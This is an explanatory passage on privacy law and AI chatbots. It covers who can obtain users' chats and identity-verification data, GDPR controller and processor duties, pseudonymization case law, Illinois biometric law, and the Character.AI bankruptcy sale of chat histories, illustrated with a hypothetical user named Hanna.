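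In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over violent content. Its staff discussed calling the police but decided that the danger wasn't imminent enough to meet that threshold. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later found that the killer had opened a second account after the ban, and it promised to refer more cases to the police. A verified name would have made the ban harder to evade and any report to the police more useful. But most people who write something alarming never act on it, so a lower threshold means that employees send more harmless people's chats to the police, with names attached.

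Users can control training more easily. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts whether it could train models on their chats. If a user agrees, it keeps their chats for up to five years; otherwise, it normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The choice therefore also affects how much a thief or a court could find. ChatGPT has a similar setting, but rating a reply may still make the whole conversation available for training. Neither setting prevents the companies from reviewing chats for abuse.

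Courts can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers. If Hanna had deleted Robin Vale's questions that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep them. The duty to preserve new chats ended in late September, but OpenAI still had to keep some data from the months before. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers have to keep the chats confidential, which matters because removing identifying details doesn't protect writers well on its own.

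Hanna's questions about her divorce may also be less private than a talk with her lawyer, though she might assume otherwise. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose users' data. Other courts may decide differently on other facts. Her husband's lawyer could demand the chats from Hanna herself, and using a pseudonym would not excuse her from handing them over.

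Police can also use the text of a chat to ask a provider who wrote it. In October 2025, Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported on what appeared to be the first known federal warrant of this kind. Investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse site, who had told an undercover agent about some of his harmless ChatGPT prompts. They asked OpenAI for details of the account that had entered those prompts. The investigators had other evidence of who he was, but if an account has a verified name, such a warrant could be enough on its own to identify the user.

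These requests were rare in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests and disclosing information from 132 accounts, about one account for every two million weekly users at the time. That was before age prediction and the warrant that Forbes described, so current figures are probably higher. The count also leaves out cases in which OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

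A company can disclose only what it has. If it keeps just the result "over 18" from an age check, police with a warrant for Robin Vale's legal name would get an email address and perhaps a payment record. They could still ask the vendor for the passport image while it keeps one, which may be for days or months. Celeste asked Persona what legal process the police would need to get such data, and Song didn't answer the question in the emails. Trail of Bits looked for a back door, but an agency with a valid court order could get the data without one.

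If ChatGPT asks Hanna to prove her age, she can therefore wait and use the limited version while she deletes the conversations she wouldn't want under her own name. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. If she verifies after that, her date of birth will be added to an account with much less in it.

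## Deciding who is responsible for protecting identity data

Deleting old conversations limits what a leak can reveal, but Hanna can't inspect the vendor's servers or choose its contractors. If her passport image leaks, who is responsible depends on which company decided to collect it, which companies held it, and where she lives. European law assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. The United States has no general equivalent, so responsibility there depends on state statutes, consumer protection cases and contracts.

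### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that operate in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people there, so it protects someone in Denmark who uses an American chatbot. Most duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller and may act only on the controller's documented instructions.

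Anthropic describes itself as the controller for Claude's ID checks, although Persona collects and holds the images. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2018 case about a Facebook page that a party can share a controller's responsibility without having access to the data. Because Anthropic makes the decisions about the checks, a European user can complain to Anthropic, which can't refer her to Persona.

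The vendor must still secure the data, delete or return it when the contract ends, and tell the controller about breaches. It needs the controller's permission to hire subcontractors, must hold them to the same terms, and is fully liable to the controller if they don't meet those terms.

A processor that starts using data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Anthropic's contracts let its partners use the data only "to provide and support verification and fraud prevention". If Persona compares Claude users' faces with one another on Anthropic's instructions, it acts as a processor. If it pooled faces from all its clients to improve its own fraud product, it would probably be a controller for the pool, and would need its own legal ground and have to notify the people whose faces it included. Anthropic's help page doesn't specify whose fraud prevention the data may support,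 so this is worth asking.

When two companies make the decisions together, they are joint controllers. If the chatbot company and the epilepsy forum ran a shared service for recognizing banned users, they would have to agree on who does what and tell users the main points of that agreement. A user could still bring a claim against either one.

### Security and the 72-hour clock

Controllers and processors must both provide security appropriate to the risk, taking cost and available technology into account. After thieves stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach doesn't prove the security was inadequate. But it also held that the controller has to prove it was adequate, which helps users, who have no way to check this themselves.

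The controller must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, as it almost certainly is when passport images are stolen, the controller must also tell them without undue delay.

Processors have no fixed deadline for reporting a breach to the controller, but they must do so "without undue delay". Regulators treat the controller as aware of the breach only once the processor has told it. Suppose a support contractor notices a theft at 9:00 on Monday and tells the vendor at 15:00 on Tuesday, and the vendor tells the chatbot company at 10:00 on Wednesday. The company's report is due 72 hours later, at 10:00 on Saturday, which is 121 hours after the discovery. If contracts gave the contractor and the vendor 12 hours each to pass on the news, the report would be due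 at most 96 hours after the discovery.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule on reporting breaches. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, controllers would have to report only breaches that pose a high risk, through a single portal. Controllers would judge the risk themselves, and regulators couldn't correct a wrong judgment about a breach they never heard of.

### Issuers, employers, forums and model providers

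A credential issuer controls whether its statements are accurate and its signing key is secure. EU identity law makes companies that issue such credentials liable for damage they cause deliberately or by negligence. A passport office, however, has no say over which websites ask for a photograph of the passport.

An employer controls the work account. Under the GDPR, the hospital would be the controller of what Hanna types there, and the AI company would usually be its processor. In the US, health-privacy law protects the hospital's patients, but not what Hanna writes about her own illness on a forum. Disability law helps her more, since it limits when an employer may ask about an illness and forbids firing her for an illness that doesn't stop her from doing the job. But a violation would be hard to prove, because a manager who traced quietheron to her has no reason to mention it.

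A forum decides whether strangers and search engines can read its posts, and whether anyone can download them in bulk. European law may soon require forums to do more. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered an online advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The court held that the marketplace was a controller of the data in the advertisement. Before publishing sensitive data, the marketplace had to check that the advertiser was the person described or had her consent. If courts applied this to discussion forums, an epilepsy forum might have to identify its members to protect their privacy.

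The provider of a model that does the tracing controls what the model will do for strangers and can ban customers who misuse it, but it has no such control over an open model that people run themselves. The person who asks for the tracing usually bears the main responsibility. A company that did the tracing in Europe would be a controller under the GDPR and would need a legal ground, with stricter conditions for health data. A husband searching privately might fall under the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity, but not if he published what he found. In the US, working out who wrote public posts is mostly legal, and the law generally applies only if the person who does it goes on to stalk, harass or discriminate.

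### When a code still counts as a name

All the European duties apply only to personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person. The test considers any means of identification "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. Companies often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymization. For years it was unclear whether a recipient without the key held personal data.

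The leading case arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about this. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, known as *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. The ruling, summarized in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), has three parts.

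- A person's opinion relates to that person by its nature, so nobody has to analyze its content or effects first.
- Coded data aren't personal data for everyone in every case. If a recipient really can't identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the organization collects them, and the organization's own ability to identify people is what counts. The agency had the key, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whatever Deloitte could work out.

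The ruling interpreted a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR uses identical definitions. If the chatbot company gave a research firm the Robin Vale conversations under a code, the conversations would be personal data for the company, which would have to name the firm, or at least the kind of firm, in its privacy notice. The research firm's GDPR duties toward Hanna would depend on whether it could identify her.

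The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymization in January 2025 and had to reconsider them after the ruling. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) describes a consultation with 115 participants in December 2025. The guidelines were still in progress in February 2026.

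In July 2026 the EDPB issued a second draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which follows the ruling. It offers two ways to decide whether data are anonymous. In the contextual approach, a company assesses each recipient's abilities separately. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients. Under the contextual approach, the same dataset can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains.

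In November 2025, the Commission proposed going further in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not have been personal for a company that couldn't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Under existing case law, passing data to someone able to identify people can make the data personal for the sender too, so the change would have removed a reason for companies to check who receives their data.

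The proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data has little support. In a joint statement, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) urged lawmakers not to adopt it. Weeks later, IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that the member states had cut it from their version, and it was still missing from the text of 21 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The European Parliament's lead drafter, Marina Kaljurand, also opposed it, Tar (2026) reported in July in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. Companies should plan around the current definition and the court's reading of it.

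### What cheap tracing does to the test

Cost and time are part of the legal test, and language models have reduced both. Li's attempts to name the interviewed scientists cost less than 50 cents each, so four passes over all 1,250 interviews would cost less than $2,500. Ten years ago the same work would have taken investigators months, and a publisher could reasonably have called it disproportionate, but that is no longer a reasonable claim.

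There are two good replies. First, a firm that can identify someone won't necessarily try. A research firm may be very unlikely to look for Robin Vale's identity if it has no interest in it, its contract forbids finding out, and it logs its staff's searches. Second, tracing fails for most people. Only 3.4% of those interviews led to a consistent match.

The first reply works for data that stay with a known recipient, but not for published data, because somebody among millions of readers will have a motive. The second is weaker than it looks. The publisher can't tell in advance which 43 people an agent will find, so the safer course is to treat the whole set as personal data.

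A legal ban on tracing also offers less protection than it once did. In 2016 the Court of Justice indicated that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. But Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the new draft, unlawful identification can sometimes count as reasonably likely. Sidley adds that a probable match or an inference can count as a link, so a publisher can't rely on the attacker being unsure.

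Cheap tracing also undermines the contextual approach, which assumes that some recipients are much better at identifying people than others. An agent that anyone can rent for a dollar narrows that gap, though recipients still differ in what they already know and in their reasons for trying to identify people. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends periodically rechecking anonymized datasets, but this helps only while the company can still withdraw the data.

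### American rules on faces, breaches and promises

Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the toughest American statute for identity checks. Before a company scans the geometry of someone's face, it must tell them in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the scan, and get their written consent, which can be electronic. It must publish a deletion schedule and destroy the scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Photographs don't count as biometric identifiers, but courts have let people sue over face scans that software made from photographs.

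People can sue under the Act without showing harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or deliberate one. Illinois' highest court ruled in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation. In 2024, legislators limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

Verification vendors have often been sued. Onfido, which compared users' selfies with their IDs for other companies, agreed in 2023 to pay $28.5 million to settle a lawsuit. DoorDash delivery drivers sued Persona, and in 2024 an Illinois appeals court refused to let Persona rely on the arbitration clause in the drivers' contract with DoorDash. A vendor therefore may not be protected by its client's contract with users.

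Companies can also be sued for not checking users' ages or identities. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* describes claims that the chatbot company violated the state's privacy law by failing to set up age gates, obtain parents' consent or verify identities. A company can satisfy both kinds of law by getting consent for the scan and deleting it promptly.

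Every state requires companies to tell residents when thieves take certain kinds of data, usually a name together with something like a driver's license number. California's list includes passport numbers, but some states' lists don't. Deadlines range from 30 days in some states to no fixed number of days in others. These laws were written to address fraud and cover other harms poorly. A stolen table showing that Hanna is Robin Vale might require no notice if it contained none of the data on her state's list. Under the GDPR, it would be personal data like any other. California also lets residents sue for roughly $100 to $800 each if poor security led to the theft of unencrypted data on its list.

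The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any state. In 2023 it accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. That year the online counseling service BetterHelp also agreed to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had shared clients' health information with advertisers after promising privacy. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so an empty privacy promise may cost a company little until it is under an FTC order.

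### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company's promises to protect identity data are weakest when it runs out of money. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale includes more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat comes with the user's profile and IP address, plus a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists.

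The company told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous", and that a chatbot had assured users their conversations would stay private unless they agreed otherwise.

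In 2000 the bankrupt toy seller Toysmart tried to sell its customer list, including children's names and birthdays, after promising never to share it. Since 2005, Congress has required a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids such a sale either to follow the policy or to have an independent ombudsman review the sale and a judge find that it breaks no other law. In Character.AI's case, the judge ordered an ombudsman at the states' urging, and the government chose the privacy specialist Lucy Thompson, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

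On 14 November the company picked an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed one day earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, later turned out to be behind it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the signed contract required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent and shielding the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. Character.AI's assurances about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period after that.

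Forty-two attorneys general from both parties objected to Character.AI's planned auction of chats. Their filing, quoted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), argued that state law bars the sale of chats that users "created when they were minors" or that contain sensitive data. They also asked that any sale carry conditions to protect users.

According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of over $32 million, and no accounts or data of under-18 users will transfer. The buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories so that the service can continue. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A hearing on approval is set for 7 and 8 December, and the company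 expects to close the sale around the end of the month.

The exclusion depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chats since November 2025, which gave teenagers who wanted to continue a reason to claim to be older. If 5% of the roughly 19 million remaining accounts belonged to such teenagers, the buyer would get about 950,000 children's chat histories. The announcement also refers to under-18 users, not to chats from when a user was under 18, so it may not cover someone who confided in a "therapist" at 16 and is now 19. The sale also includes the AI models. Kentucky alleges that the company used people's data to fine-tune its model, and if that included children's chats, leaving out the accounts won't remove what the model learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’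 Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the models were built.

Customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025, were in a better starting position than Character.AI's users. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that every version of 23andMe's privacy statement since 2007 had warned customers that a sale of the company might include their data, and had required any buyer to follow the same statement. Character.AI's buyer has announced that it is "committed to maintaining" high standards. Unless the judge writes that commitment into the order, users will have to rely mainly on general consumer protection and privacy law to enforce it.

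### Duties and remedies after one breach

Suppose the contractor in the earlier timeline lost the passport images and selfies of 14,000 people, each stored with the reference number of the person's chatbot account. One of them is a Danish user, and another is Hanna, who we will assume lives in Illinois.

| Party | What it must do | What the Danish user can claim | What Hanna can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
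| Chatbot company (controller) | Report within 72 hours, tell users | Compensation, unless the company proves it wasn't at fault | Notice, if her state's list covers the data; perhaps damages for negligence or a broken promise |
| Verification vendor (processor) | Tell the chatbot company promptly, shut the contractor's login | Compensation, if it broke a processor's duty or its instructions | $1,000 to $5,000, if it scanned her face without written consent or stored the scan carelessly |
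| Support contractor | Tell the vendor promptly | The same as from the vendor | Perhaps damages for negligence |
| Passport office | Replace the passport when asked | Nothing | Nothing |
| State that required the check | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

The Danish user has an easier claim than Hanna. She must show damage, but a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Any company that is partly responsible owes her the full amount, and the companies then divide it among themselves. Hanna may have to find out which company failed and show that the failure caused her actual harm, and the chatbot's terms may require her to go to arbitration.

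If 600 of the 14,000 lived in Illinois and the vendor never got written consent, it would owe between $600,000 and $3 million there. That liability comes from the missing consent, so a vendor that had good consent forms, had deleted the face scans and lost only photographs might owe nothing under the Act.

Neither remedy fixes Hanna's worst loss, which is that the thief knows from the reference number that she is Robin Vale. She can replace the passport, but no payment makes that secret again. The chatbot company could have reduced the damage by giving the vendor a random number for each check and deleting the record that matched that number to an account once the check ended.

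### Whether the state should pay

Governments that require identity checks usually bear none of the cost when the data leak. The argument for making them pay is that they create the risk. A shop that must scan every customer's ID can't avoid that risk, and Illinois has arguably increased it by setting no deadline for cannabis shops to delete their scans. Vendors can also go bankrupt, as Character.AI did, while a state can still pay. And if legislators expected the state to pay for every leaked passport, they would have a reason to accept weaker proof of age.

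The case against making the state liable is that the company, not the state, picks the vendor and decides how long to keep the images. If taxpayers covered the losses, companies would spend less on preventing them. A state that had to pay would also want to supervise the data closely, and possibly hold them, which is what many critics of the checks fear most. In the US, states can also generally be sued for damages only if they consent.

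Under a narrow EU rule, a member state is already liable if it deliberately or negligently allows an electronic ID it has put forward for use across borders to identify the wrong person. That idea could be extended to make states liable for whatever their laws require and companies liable for the rest. A state would pay if it required a passport where an estimate from a selfie would do, or if it required companies to keep images. A company would pay if it kept images by choice. New York's chatbot law, which orders deletion and voids liability waivers, would then create very little liability for the state.

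### How much to expect of users

Companies often reply to complaints by pointing to the terms that users accepted. Hanna could read them, but if she used twelve services whose policies each took 15 minutes to read and changed three times a year, reading every version would take her nine hours a year, not counting the policies of vendors whose names she doesn't know. In the 23andMe case, the court noted that the company didn't require customers to read its documents. The law scholar Andelka Phillips reviewed 71 contracts of DNA-testing companies for an earlier study, and argues in *The Ticker Tape* that such contracts commonly include terms open to challenge as unfair. Customers couldn't have negotiated these terms even if they had read them more carefully.

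Some protection still depends on the user. No regulator can stop quietheron from posting her birthday, and the chatbot company can't stop Hanna from leaving the family mailbox open on her husband's laptop. It is reasonable to expect her to keep her accounts apart, think about what she posts, and replace a document once someone tells her it has leaked, but not to judge a vendor's retention settings, which even the vendor's own clients sometimes get wrong.

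Much of what users can do also depends on being told in time. Adults who don't want their Character.AI chats to go to the buyer can try to delete their accounts before the sale closes, but people who stopped using the app years ago may not know that it is for sale. Even when users delete their accounts in time, the company may have to keep copies for the lawsuits against it.
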